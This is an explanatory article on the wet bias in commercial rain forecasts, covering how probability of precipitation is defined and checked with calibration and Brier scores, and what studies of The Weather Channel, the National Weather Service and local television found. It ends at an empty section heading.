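# Wet bias: why commercial weather forecasts overstated the chance of rain

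## What a "chance of rain" means and how it is checked

Wet bias is the tendency of some weather forecasters to overstate the chance of rain, so that it rains less often than they predict. The American statistician and writer Nate Silver made it widely known in September 2012, first in the New York Times Magazine and then in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. In the magazine article, excerpted at length in Curry's *The weatherman is not a moron*, Silver wrote that for years, when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The book repeats the figure with the word "historically" added. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on an Econlib post (2014), Silver adds that the channel's meteorologists fudge a little "under certain conditions".

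So the original claim covers one company, one stated number and a past period. Silver's figure means that about one in twenty of the days labelled 20% were wet. It doesn't show how other days with a real 5% chance were labelled, and some of them may well have been given 0% or 10%. Retellings tend to be broader. The reader at Econlib, for example, reversed the claim to say that many organisations report a true 5% chance as 20%, which doesn't follow from Silver's figure.

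The National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts since 1965, according to *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980). The Weather Channel is a private company with a website and a cable network. The network reached more than 87 million households at the time of *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), which found that it rained after 5.5% of the channel's same-day forecasts of a 20% chance. Local television stations employ their own meteorologists, and Silver's book criticizes the stations more harshly than The Weather Channel. Eric Floehr's company, ForecastWatch, collects published forecasts and compares them with the weather that followed. According to its *Best Sellers* (2019), Silver approached Floehr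 while researching the book, and Floehr's comparison showed that The Weather Channel and AccuWeather, another commercial forecaster, regularly overstated the chance of rain. The Weather Service's probabilities were closer to how often it rained.

### What the percentage refers to

The National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product Specifications Document* (2020) defines the probability of precipitation, or PoP, as the likelihood of measurable precipitation at a particular point during a specified period. "Measurable" means at least 0.01 inch of rain, or of water from melted snow or sleet. Changing the place, period or threshold changes the probability, even if the weather and the forecaster's opinion of it stay the same.

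The chance of rain applies to any single spot in the forecast area. A forecaster can calculate it by multiplying how sure they are that rain will form or arrive by the share of the area they expect it to cover. In the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, a forecaster who is 80% sure of rain over half the area gives a 40% chance, and so does one who is 40% sure of rain over all of it. Neither forecast means that it will rain over 40% of the area or for 40% of the time.

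Many people read the number differently. Murphy and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what the forecast meant. 39% picked the chance of rain at a point, and 56% picked the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Rain somewhere in the area is more likely than rain at a point (80% against 40% in the first example above), so people who read the forecast this way will tend to think that even a perfect forecaster understates the chance of rain. Professionals disagree too. In *Through the Eyes of the Experts* (2014), a survey of more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters, only 8% believed that the definition had been used consistently. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in *The importance of definitions* (2008), AccuWeather counted only rain at the official verification site.

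The period a forecast covers also varies. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* allows anything from 1 to 12 hours. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) found in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that The Weather Channel's daytime figure covered 7 am to 7 pm local time, while the Weather Service's covered 4 am to 4 pm on the Pacific coast in winter. Another provider, CustomWeather, gave a chance for the whole 24 hours. Rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour windows they studied and about 31% of the 24-hour ones. CustomWeather's percentages should therefore have been higher than the other two providers', and a person comparing forecasts could easily mistake a longer window for a wet bias.

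Bickel and Kim report that The Weather Channel also set its 12-hour chance of rain to the highest hourly chance in that window. This is the lowest figure consistent with the hourly chances, because rain in any hour counts as rain in the window. If three hours each had an independent 20% chance of rain, the chance of rain in at least one of them would be 49%, but the rule would give 20%. Taken alone, the rule therefore biased the channel's forecasts towards understating the chance of rain.

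The threshold matters mostly on days with very little rain. A day when drizzle wets a windscreen but leaves only a trace in the gauge counts as dry. The Weather Service rounds to the nearest 10% and does not have to print a figure of 20% or less, so anyone checking its forecasts has to decide what a blank means. Bickel and colleagues counted it as 0% because they thought most users would.

### Checking a probability against the record

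A 10% chance of rain means that rain should follow about one in ten such forecasts. Jason Samenow, a meteorologist at the Washington Post, explained in NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity your weather questions answered* (2014) that after a 20% forecast, rain should fall in "two of every 10 weather situations like it". Occasional wet days are therefore expected after 10% forecasts, and a single day can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A forecaster who says 10% on thirty independent days, and has the chance exactly right each time, still has a 96% probability of seeing at least one wet day.

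Testing a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. The checker groups them by the stated chance of rain and counts how often it rained in each group. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained after about 10% of the 10% forecasts, about 20% of the 20% forecasts, and so on.

How close is close enough depends on the size of the pile. For a stated chance f and N forecasts, Bickel and Kim used the range

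f ± 2.576 × √(f(1−f)/N),

which should contain the observed frequency 99% of the time if f is right. For forecasts of 20%, the range runs from about 4% to 36% with 40 forecasts, from 10% to 30% with 100, and from 18.5% to 21.5% with 5,000. Two wet days after forty 20% forecasts is a rate of 5%, exactly Silver's figure, and it would not be enough to convict anybody. Five wet days after a hundred would. In practice the range should be somewhat wider, because the formula treats forecasts as independent. Bickel and colleagues concede that they are not: one storm can wet many towns at once. All this makes a viewer's memory of a few spoiled or unspoiled weekends worth very little as evidence of bias.

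A quicker check is the mean error, which is the average stated chance of rain minus how often it rained. A positive mean error shows that the forecasts were too wet overall. But a forecaster who is too wet on some days and too dry on others may still have a mean error of zero, as the meteorologists' reference site *Forecast verification* warns. In Bickel and colleagues' data, The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts for April to September had a mean error of 0.006, or about half a percentage point, yet rain followed its 70% forecasts 84% of the time.

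People use "wet bias" to mean either that stated chances of rain are too high on average (a positive mean error) or that they are too high at one part of the scale. A forecaster can have either bias without the other. Silver's claim that it rained 5% of the time when the stated chance was 20% concerns one part of the scale and doesn't give the mean error.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. The base rate is how often it rains at a place over the whole record, regardless of the forecast. If that rate is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% every day will be perfectly calibrated, with a mean error of zero, but will tell people nothing they could not find in an almanac. Bickel and Kim describe such forecasts as "well calibrated, but not sharp". A useful forecaster must also separate the wetter days from the drier ones, and measuring how well they do this requires a score.

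### The Brier score and honesty

The usual measure of accuracy for these forecasts is the Brier score. It counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, squares the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, and averages the squares over all forecasts. A lower score is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the day is dry and 0.64 if it is wet.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and states q. With probability p it rains, and the score is (1−q)². With probability 1−p it stays dry, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

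p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The first term, p(1−p), depends only on how uncertain the day is, not on q. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by stating the chance they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If they believe the chance is 5%, stating 5% gives an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Stating 20% adds 0.15² = 0.0225, which raises the expected score to 0.07, nearly 50% higher.

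Some sensible-looking scores can encourage forecasters to announce a chance they don't believe. One example is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and announces q, the expected gap is 0.3(1−q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0. The forecaster would do best to announce 0% even though rain was a serious possibility.

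Understating a chance by 15 points adds as much to the Brier penalty as overstating it by 15. Small departures add little, so saying 10% instead of 5% adds only 0.0025. The penalty does not reflect the harm a missed shower does to someone caught in it. *Forecast verification* notes that squared-error scores heavily penalize deliberate overforecasting of rare events, even where a miss is expensive enough to justify it, as with fog at an airport. The derivation holds only for a forecaster who is trying to lower the score.

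A forecast probability can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. A University of Georgia climatologist, writing for UGA Extension, recalled a study of Weather Service staff whose employer graded them on overall accuracy. When they were unsure, they most often said about 30%, because that gave them the lowest total error. If 30% was near the local base rate, those forecasts were roughly calibrated but told the public almost nothing.

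The skill score is meant to detect this. It is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of someone who always states the base rate. Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse. In an invented town, it rains on 20 days in 100. The sky looks settled on 80 of the 100 days, and 8 of those turn out wet; it looks unsettled on the other 20, and 12 of those turn out wet.

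| Forecaster | Says on settled days | Says on unsettled days | Mean error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0% |
| Calibrated | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.120 | 25% |
| Hedges towards the middle | 15% | 40% | 0 | 0.130 | 19% |
| Wet-biased on settled days | 25% | 60% | +0.12 | 0.138 | 14% |

The hedger's forecasts are wrong for both kinds of day, but the errors average to zero. Someone who checked only averages would pass the hedger and the almanac-reader as well as the calibrated forecaster.

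### What wet bias is not

Wet bias differs from general inaccuracy. The wet-biased forecaster in the table overstates the chance of rain on four days out of five, but still has more skill than the perfectly calibrated one who always gives the base rate. The overstatement is also consistent, so a listener who knew about it could read 25% as 10% and get all the information the calibrated forecaster provides. A forecast can also be very inaccurate without a wet bias, if it understates the chance of rain as often as it overstates it.

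A weather icon can suggest rain even when the stated chance is low. *Weather icons* (2008), written by a bicycle commuter, describes three websites that gave less-than-even odds of bad weather but all showed thunderclouds, lightning and slanting rain. Several times the commuter had planned to drive, then read the small print and cycled, and the rides had so far been "pretty dry". That is roughly what should happen if the printed numbers were right and the pictures exaggerated the risk. Words can mislead in the same way. *The importance of definitions* reproduces a survey from Juneau, Alaska, in which people took "isolated" showers to mean a 34% chance on average, where the Weather Service meant 10%. A test for wet bias has to use the stated probability, because counting every cloud symbol as a forecast of rain would produce many false alarms.

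Meteorologists also sometimes speak of a wet bias in a computer model, meaning that the model produces rain too often or too much of it. An undated NOAA slide, *Bias Comparison of 12-36 HR MRF and Early Eta Forecasts*, reports that two older American models, the MRF and the AVN, overpredicted rainfall at every threshold, and the heavier amounts especially in spring and summer. The usual measure of this bias is the number of times the model forecast rain divided by the number of times it rained. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a made-up year with 120 forecast rain days and 105 actual ones, for a ratio of 1.14. The ratio applies to yes-or-no forecasts and doesn't involve probabilities. A model's excess rain can raise the published chance of rain, but forecasters who know about the bias can correct for it first. Even if the model were flawless, a company could still change its 5%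 chance of rain to 20% before publishing it.

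## What the measurements found

### The Weather Channel, 2004 to 2006

The closest match to Silver's 20% figure comes from Bickel and Kim, who saved The Weather Channel's ten-day forecasts from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. The channel kept no archive, so they collected the forecasts from its website every day at 11:30 am Central time. They began with one city in each of the 50 states and dropped eight because the nearest weather station was more than 20 km away. That left 42 cities and about 169,000 forecasts, from the same day to nine days ahead. For same-day forecasts, they ignored rain that fell before the forecast came out.

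The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained only 18.0% of the time, a mean error of 5.2 percentage points. Most of the error came from low forecasts. The channel gave a 20% chance in 4,930 of its 17,338 same-day forecasts, more often than any other figure, and rain followed only 5.5% of them. Chance would not produce a gap that large in so many forecasts. The 10% and 30% forecasts also failed the calibration test. Forecasts from 40% to 90% passed, and Bickel and Kim concluded that people could take them at face value.

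The 20% forecasts account for most of the overall wet bias. They made up 28.4% of the same-day total and were 14.5 points too high, so they contributed 0.284 × 0.145 = 0.041 to the mean error of 0.052. They did much less damage to the Brier score, because it squares the gap:

0.284 × 0.145² ≈ 0.006.

The channel's same-day Brier score was 0.095. If it had forecast a 5.5% chance of rain whenever it forecast 20%, the score would have fallen to about 0.089, and its skill score would have risen from 36% to about 40%. A company could therefore make this error every day and lose little in a ranking by overall accuracy.

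The bias was much larger in the warm season. From April to September the mean error of same-day forecasts was +0.086, against +0.029 from October to March, even though it rained slightly less often in the warm season. On days that stayed dry, the channel's most common forecast was 0% in the cool season and 20% in the warm season. Warm-season forecasts had about half the skill of cool-season ones.

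Some of the long-range forecasts, which retellings leave out, were further off than the famous 20% forecasts. The channel gave a 60% chance of rain in 4,082 of its 16,815 eight-day forecasts, nearly a quarter. It gave 60% in another 2,306 nine-day forecasts, but at that range it rained no more than 32% of the time, whatever chance the channel gave, so those 60% forecasts were at least 28 points too high. The eight-day and nine-day forecasts both had negative skill, meaning they were less accurate than forecasts based only on how often it usually rains.

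### A larger sample, 2008 to 2010

Bickel and colleagues repeated the test with 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations across the contiguous United States, from 1 November 2008 to 31 October 2010. They covered the National Weather Service and CustomWeather as well as The Weather Channel. They collected forecasts at 6 pm Eastern time, too late for a same-day forecast, so their shortest lead time was one day. The newer data therefore include no same-day forecasts like those that produced the 5.5% figure.

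Over all lead times combined, The Weather Channel's forecasts were now slightly too dry, with a mean error of −0.008 in the cool season and −0.012 in the warm season. The table compares the channel's mean errors in the two studies, in percentage points. A plus sign means the forecasts were too wet.

| Lead time | Cool season, 2004–06 | Warm season, 2004–06 | Cool season, 2008–10 | Warm season, 2008–10 |
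|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | +2.9 | +8.6 | not studied | not studied |
| 1 day | +1.4 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| 2 days | +1.7 | +4.9 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 days | +2.2 | +4.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| 5 days | +1.1 | +3.5 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| 7 days | −2.7 | +0.4 | −5.0 | −4.3 |
| 8 days | +2.6 | +9.1 | +2.3 | +2.8 |

The first study's bias of +5.2 points and the second's of about −1 don't show that the channel eliminated its wet bias, because the first figure is for same-day forecasts and the second averages nine longer lead times, several of which had a dry bias. Forecasts made one day ahead are a better comparison. Their warm-season bias nearly disappeared, falling from +6.4 to +0.6, while their cool-season bias grew from +1.4 to +3.2. Even these figures cover different places and were collected at different hours, so they can't show how much the channel changed its forecasting. The same-day bias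 may have persisted through 2010.

The National Weather Service's forecasts were drier still, with a mean error ranging from −1.7 points for one-day forecasts in the cool season to −6.0 points for three-day forecasts in the warm season. Part of this error comes from treating a missing percentage as 0%, since the Service usually left out a 10% chance. For instance, if half its forecasts gave no percentage and the actual chance of rain in those cases averaged 5%, that rule alone would shift the mean error by −2.5 points. But the rule can't explain the whole error, because the Service's one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% also tended to be too low, by roughly 5 points in the warm season.

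At every lead time that Bickel and colleagues could compare, The Weather Channel's average stated chance of rain was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the Weather Service's. Using the Weather Service's forecasts as the benchmark would have made the channel look too wet even at a lead time of three days, where its forecasts were too dry compared with rain gauge records.

Silver wrote that when the Weather Service forecasts a 20% chance of rain, it really does rain 20% of the time. The 2008–2010 data nearly support this for one-day forecasts in the warm season. Of those forecasts, only the Service's 10% and 90% forecasts passed the calibration test. The 20% and 30% forecasts narrowly failed, but in a sample this large, an error of about one percentage point is enough to fail.

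The measurements give less support to Silver's broader claim that most commercial forecasts have a wet bias. CustomWeather is also a commercial company, and its forecasts understated the chance of rain at every lead time in both seasons. Its next-day forecasts for the warm season were 6.4 points too low on average, the largest mean error of any provider in the study.

The Weather Service's forecasts had more skill than The Weather Channel's. One day ahead, the Service scored 46.9% to the channel's 42.0% in the cool season and 35.8% to 33.0% in the warm season. The Service had a small advantage in the western states because its forecasts there looked up to three hours less far ahead. In the Northeast, where the two forecasts covered the same hours, it still led by 49.7% to 44.1% in the cool season. The channel scored higher in California and Nevada in the cool season, one and two days ahead,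 despite its longer lead time.

### What a 20% forecast was worth, region by region

The 2008–2010 data also appear in *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of regional tables that show how often it rained for each percentage The Weather Channel forecast. The figures below are for 20% forecasts in six of the nine US climate regions.

| Region | 1 day ahead, warm season | 1 day ahead, cool season | All lead times, warm season | All lead times, cool season |
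|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 12% | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Central | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| West | 7% | 13% | 10% | 16% |
| Southwest | 11% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| South | 11% | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| East North Central | 11% | 7% | 18% | 14% |

With all lead times pooled, rain followed 12% to 18% of the 20% forecasts in the cool season and 10% to 20% in the warm season, a much milder wet bias than Silver's 5%. But pooling makes the channel's forecasts look more accurate than they were. In the Central region in the warm season, rain followed 12% of the 20% forecasts made one day ahead and 28% of those made eight or nine days ahead. These opposite errors cancel, giving a pooled rate of 20%. At the longest range, the forecasts were so weakly related to the weather that rain came at roughly its usual rate whatever the channel predicted.

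The one-day columns are therefore the better guide for someone deciding about tomorrow. After a 20% forecast for the next day, it rained only 6% to 13% of the time, so the forecast was too high in all six regions and both seasons. A reader in most of these places could have halved it and been about right. In the Southwest in winter, Silver's figure of one in twenty was nearly correct even a day ahead.

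One-day forecasts of 10% were also too wet, with rain after 2% to 6% of them, but many higher forecasts were too dry. In the Southeast in the cool season, it rained after 63% of the channel's 50% forecasts and 87% of its 70% forecasts.

The sample sizes printed under the tables may be unreliable. The Southwest and East North Central tables list the same totals as each other in both seasons, which looks like a copying error. The rain frequencies in the two tables differ.

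### Local television

The worst figures Silver cites are for local television, and they come from a school assignment. According to PRI's *Bad weather* (2008), Stefanie Eggleston's fifth-grade teacher in Missouri asked her to track the temperature and rainfall at home for a week. She and her father, J.D. Eggleston, continued for seven months in 2007. They recorded the 10 pm newscast on all the local networks and wrote down the forecasts, along with those from the National Weather Service. The blog Freakonomics published J.D. Eggleston's report in April 2008.

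When a Kansas City meteorologist gave a 100% chance of rain, it failed to rain about a third of the time, according to a passage of Silver's book quoted at Econlib. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016) reports from Silver's charts that rain followed about 68% of the local stations' 100% forecasts, 92% of The Weather Channel's and 98% of the Weather Service's.

If the Egglestons' record of the rain was right, the stations were plainly overconfident, but how overconfident is much less certain. In seven months in one city, a station won't call rain certain on many days. If there were 40 such forecasts and rain followed 68% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 87%. Pooling several stations' forecasts would narrow that range less than adding the same number of independent forecasts, because the stations were all forecasting the same storms.

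The study drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In Bad Mom Good Mom's *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008), a member of the American Meteorological Society objected that the report didn't explain how the family had decided whether it rained. If they had relied on their own backyard, it might have had an unusual microclimate, and a storm that arrived a few hours late might have counted as a missed forecast. The objection is serious, because a household gauge that misses very light rain would make any forecaster appear to overstate the chance of rain. Using a single spot is less of a problem if the stations followed the Weather Service's definition.

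The same post and another blog, *Freakonomics and Statistical Illiteracy* (2008), also complained that the study had no baseline. The second blog argued that a forecaster must be judged against a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Measuring skill does require such a comparison, but calibration can be checked against the weather alone. If a station forecasts a 100% chance of rain and it stays dry a third of the time, its forecasts are wrong however well a simpler rule would have done. The Egglestons also had the Weather Service's forecasts for comparison, and Silver reported that the stations did quite a bit worse.

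An earlier study by professionals, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), suggests the opposite. It tracked forecasts from three television stations, a newspaper and the Weather Service in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Only two of the media sources gave numerical chances of rain for each of the next seven days. The others used pictures of clouds or phrases such as "kind of crummy", which cannot be scored.

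Both sources that gave numbers had a dry bias. Each made 2,247 forecasts, and it rained after about 12% of their 0% forecasts. The error grew with lead time. It rained after 3% or 4% of the 0% forecasts made one day ahead, and after 20% of those made seven days ahead. At seven days, it rained slightly more often after one source's 0% forecasts than after its 20% forecasts. As Brooks and colleagues point out, a forecaster who knows little about next week should give a probability close to the base rate, but these two sources' forecasts mostly moved towards zero.

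The Oklahoma City results show that media forecasts don't always overstate the chance of rain. They don't contradict the Kansas City figure, because they include very few forecasts in the high range where the Kansas City stations did so badly. One Oklahoma City source gave a chance above 60% only 13 times and the other only 22 times. The same station could easily forecast both 0% and 100% too often. Neither study is enough to describe American television as a whole, since each covers one city for about a year or less.

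### Since 2015

A search for newer figures on commercial forecasts and weather apps, covering 2015 to 2026, found none that compare each stated probability with how often it rained. The closest is a small private check of forecasts from 2014. *How Accurate Are Weather Forecasts?* (Robbins and a co-author, 2015) covers The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts for New York on 134 days between mid-August and December. It rained on 2 of the 11 days with a 20% forecast and on 1 of the 10 days with a 10% forecast.

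Adding up the stated chances gives an expected 26.6 wet days, and there were 30, so the forecasts were slightly too dry overall. Robbins also counted a day as wet only if at least 0.1 inch fell, ten times the usual threshold, which should have made the forecasts look wetter than they were. This is only mild evidence that the old same-day bias had shrunk by 2014, because if rain still followed only 5.5% of the channel's 20% forecasts, two or more wet days out of eleven would occur about 12% of the time.

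Later checks mostly score forecasts as right or wrong. CBS News' *How Accurate Are WBZ Weather Forecasts?* describes a Boston television meteorologist's test of forecasts from March 2016 to February 2017. The forecasts were right about whether it would rain in Boston 89% of the time a day ahead and 73% a week ahead. ForecastAdvisor's *Independent accuracy tracking*, a public comparison that uses ForecastWatch's data, likewise gives the percentage of correct rain and snow forecasts.

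Wet bias has almost no effect on such scores. If a checker treats any chance below 50% as a forecast of no rain, a company can raise every 5% forecast to 20% without changing its score. A high score can also be easy to get. In Robbins's sample, someone who predicted a dry day every morning would have been right 78% of the time. Staff at WeatheRate, a commercial service that rates local stations, compare the stations' forecasts with government weather data every day. But its formula is proprietary, according to Cronkite News Lab's *The power of earning ‘first place’ in local weather forecasting* (2021).

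ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) compared 15 providers and ranked Microsoft's probability forecasts for rain first in the world. Microsoft was also the most accurate overall, at 79.51%, just ahead of The Weather Channel at 79.23%. The published summary gives no calibration figures for either company, and the 2004–2006 data showed that a large wet bias in forecasts of a 20% chance of rain may barely affect a provider's overall accuracy.

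Some of the companies ForecastWatch ranks are also its customers. Foreca, a Finnish forecaster that came third in the 2024 analysis, is a client. The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's website and app, commissioned ForecastWatch's reports for 2017–2022 and 2021–2024, according to the small print of the company's brochure *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025). In the brochure, the company cites the second report to call itself "the world's most accurate forecaster", though ForecastWatch's own 2024 analysis ranked Microsoft first for the third year running.

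The two rankings cover different years, lead times and measures, so both can be correct, and client funding doesn't make either one false. The brochure mentions 18 measures of precipitation accuracy but has no table showing how often it rained after a 20% forecast. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the 2011 study that published such results.

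## Why the forecasts were too wet

Silver argues that commercial forecasters overstate the chance of rain on purpose, because viewers blame them more for unexpected rain than for unexpected sunshine. Bickel and Kim suggest that The Weather Channel's editing software may have left low chances of rain too high without anyone intending it. Both explanations rely heavily on one source, Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the channel.

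### The incentive to overstate

Silver argues that people notice rain that wasn't forecast more than forecast rain that doesn't fall, so a miss hurts a forecaster more than a false alarm. In his account, forecasters know this and overstate low chances of rain to protect themselves.

In a passage quoted at Econlib, Silver's book uses an everyday example to argue that people mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. They curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, likewise writes that "we all take notice" when it rains after a dry forecast. The claim is plausible, but it rests on common experience, not measurement.

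Businesses that depend on people going out do notice false alarms, which can cost them more than bad weather that wasn't forecast. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* describes a day when forecasters in Arlington, Texas, predicted downpours and thousands of baseball fans stayed home. Only a shower fell, and the Texas Rangers put their losses at $250,000. In Providence, Rhode Island, restaurant owners compared local stations' snow forecasts with the snow that fell and showed the results to station managers. Their organiser said the forecasts then moved closer to normal snowfall.

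The second step needs evidence that a miss harms the forecaster. Next TV estimates that news brings in 35% to 40% of a typical station's revenue and that weather accounts for about 30% of that, or roughly a tenth of the total. In a 2003 survey reported by Creative Loafing, 97% of news directors thought weather was the main reason people watched television news. A station that lost its weather audience would be in trouble, but these figures don't show that viewers leave after a miss.

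The evidence for the third step is much better, at least for one company. Rose told Silver that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". Because Rose worked on the channel's forecasting system, this remark is strong evidence that the company saw an advantage in overstating the chance of rain. But in the quoted words Rose doesn't say how large the bias should be, which forecasts it applied to or how anyone added it. Silver himself describes the bias in the channel's 20% forecasts as "deliberate" and adds that the channel is willing to admit it.

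The measurements in the previous section only partly support the fourth step. They show that when the forecasts gave a low chance of rain, that chance was too high. Deliberately raising the numbers would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

### What television stations wanted

The Egglestons recorded the forecasts of Kansas City's stations and asked their managers and meteorologists about accuracy. All of them said accuracy mattered. But according to the extract from the study at Overcoming Bias, one manager then admitted that "presentation takes precedence over accuracy" and that accuracy played no part in hiring meteorologists. Another said viewers cared only about the next day's forecast and that accuracy was "not a big deal" to them. None of the stations kept records of its forecasts or compared them with the weather over a long period.

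These remarks, often cited alongside Rose's, describe a different problem. Rose thought viewers would punish an unbiased forecast, while the second manager thought viewers hardly cared about accuracy. If that manager was right, a miss does a station little harm, and the second step of Silver's argument fails. A station that keeps no records also can't tell whether its 20% forecasts are too wet, so it would struggle to maintain a bias of any chosen size. Carelessness explains the Kansas City stations' unreliable 100% forecasts at least as well as a fear of misses.

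Competition gives stations another reason to exaggerate. In an essay quoted by Next TV, Anthony Socci of the American Meteorological Society blamed "endless rounds of one-upmanship" for forecasts that went beyond what the science could support, such as exact snowfall totals two or three days before a storm. When the Boston station WFXT cut its five-day forecast to four days, viewers called to complain, and the station restored the fifth day. In MPR News' *CNN: News managers pressure meteorologists to hype?* (2016), CNN meteorologist Chad Myers, who had worked at several local stations, said local news directors often tell meteorologists to hype a storm to attract viewers.

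The pressure to attract viewers mostly affects forecasts of dramatic weather, because a news director can draw far more viewers with a blizzard than with a 20% chance of a shower. Hype may explain some overconfident storm forecasts, but it doesn't explain well why forecasters would raise a 5% chance of rain to 20% on a quiet day.

Competition doesn't always lower standards. *Broadcast Meteorology and the Supply of Weather Forecasts* found that stations in places with more severe weather, particularly tornadoes, invested more in their own Doppler radar and in weathercasters certified by the American Meteorological Society. Better equipment and training don't guarantee calibrated forecasts, but these investments suggest that stations compete on more than charm. Dan Forman, the station manager of WNBC in New York, told Next TV that credibility was all a news department had.

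### The editing tool

The Weather Channel's forecasters set the chance of rain indirectly. According to Bickel and Kim, they started with computer guidance and edited the worded forecast, for example by changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed a set of weather figures as little as needed to match the new words. The cutoff for a dry forecast was a 29% chance of rain.

This could produce a wet bias. Suppose the computer guidance gives a 45% chance of rain, but the forecaster thinks the real chance is about 5% and changes the words to "partly cloudy". The software then lowers the figure only to 29%, the highest that counts as a dry forecast. The published chance is still far too high, even though the forecaster was trying to lower it.

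Bickel and Kim say only that the low-end bias "could be a by-product" of the tool, which appeared to treat all dry chances as nearly equivalent. The channel also rounded its figures and applied local rules that linked them to weather descriptions, so the 29% cutoff alone doesn't explain why so many forecasts were 20% rather than 30%. In the conference version of the study, Bickel and Kim credit their account of the process to correspondence with Rose on 14 December 2007, years before Silver published Rose's remark about being in trouble.

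The pattern of forecasts gives some support to the idea that the tool contributed to the bias. People rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, and Bickel and Kim concluded that human editing at shorter ranges added considerable skill but also introduced the bias at low chances of rain. The channel's same-day forecasts also included only 2,469 at 10%, compared with 4,316 at 0% and 4,930 at 20%. A tool that doesn't distinguish between low chances of rain could cause this gap, but so could forecasters deliberately raising 10% to 20%.

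The larger bias in summer is equally ambiguous. Forecasters probably add "isolated thunder" more often in the warm season, so the tool could distort more of the figures. But people plan more picnics then, so a forecaster worried about complaints would have more reason to overstate the chance of rain.

Rose's two explanations are compatible. The software may have created some or all of the wet bias, and the company may have been content to leave it there because it expected trouble from an unbiased forecast.

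Newer forecasting systems can develop a wet bias without a commercial motive. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines AI models that forecast rain over the next few hours. Its theory predicts that a model trained on examples with too much rain will forecast more rain than the same model trained on a representative sample. If the test data are also too wet, the model will look drier than it is, and developers who tune it to do well on the test will end up making it forecast even more rain.

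### Avoiding 50%

The best-documented deliberate distortion at The Weather Channel is its avoidance of 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that the company avoided the number because it believed users would take a 50% chance of rain to mean that the forecasters didn't know. Silver writes in his book that commercial forecasters in general worry that 50% sounds "wishy-washy", so they flip a coin and say 40% or 60%.

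Bickel and colleagues object that 50% is a strong statement when it rains only about 22% of the time, since it more than doubles the usual chance. Someone who reads 50% as ignorance is thinking of a coin toss, where both outcomes are equally common. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If forecasters moved half of their 50% forecasts up and half down, avoiding 50% would create no wet bias on average.

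The counts from 2004–2006 show where the channel avoided 50%.

| Lead time | Forecasts of 40% | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 1 day | 907 | 833 | 877 |
| 2 days | 900 | 457 | 936 |
| 3 days | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 7 days | 1,266 | 63 | 564 |
| 8 days | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 days | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

Silver's statement that commercial forecasters "rarely" give a 50% chance of rain doesn't fit the Weather Channel's forecasts for today or tomorrow. In its same-day forecasts, 50% was more common than either 40% or 60%. Forecasts of 50% became rare only from two days ahead, and at eight and nine days ahead the channel forecast 60% very often.

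Coin flips can't explain the pile of forecasts at 60%, because they would have added about as many at 40%. Even always rounding up would explain it only if the computers had produced thousands of forecasts near 50%, which would already have been much too high at a range where it never rained more than about a third of the time (see the previous section). The company's worry about 50% explains the lack of forecasts there, but the pile at 60% also required computer guidance that greatly overstated the chance of rain.

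People rarely edited these long-range forecasts, so the editing tool does not explain their wet bias either. Raymond Ban, an executive vice president at The Weather Channel, seemed to recognise the wider problem when he told Next TV that the weather industry was in many ways "pretending to know things that we don't know".

The channel's forecasts still clustered at 60% in 2008–2010, but another habit had reversed. In 2004–2006, the channel gave a 20% chance in 7,212 of its 17,075 three-day forecasts. In the later data, Bickel and colleagues found relatively few 20% forecasts three to seven days ahead and listed the avoidance of 20% among the channel's oddest habits. They thought such habits came from policies the company could easily change. Viewers probably disliked being rained on about as much as they had four years earlier, so a change this large suggests new rules or software.

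### A test of the simplest incentive model

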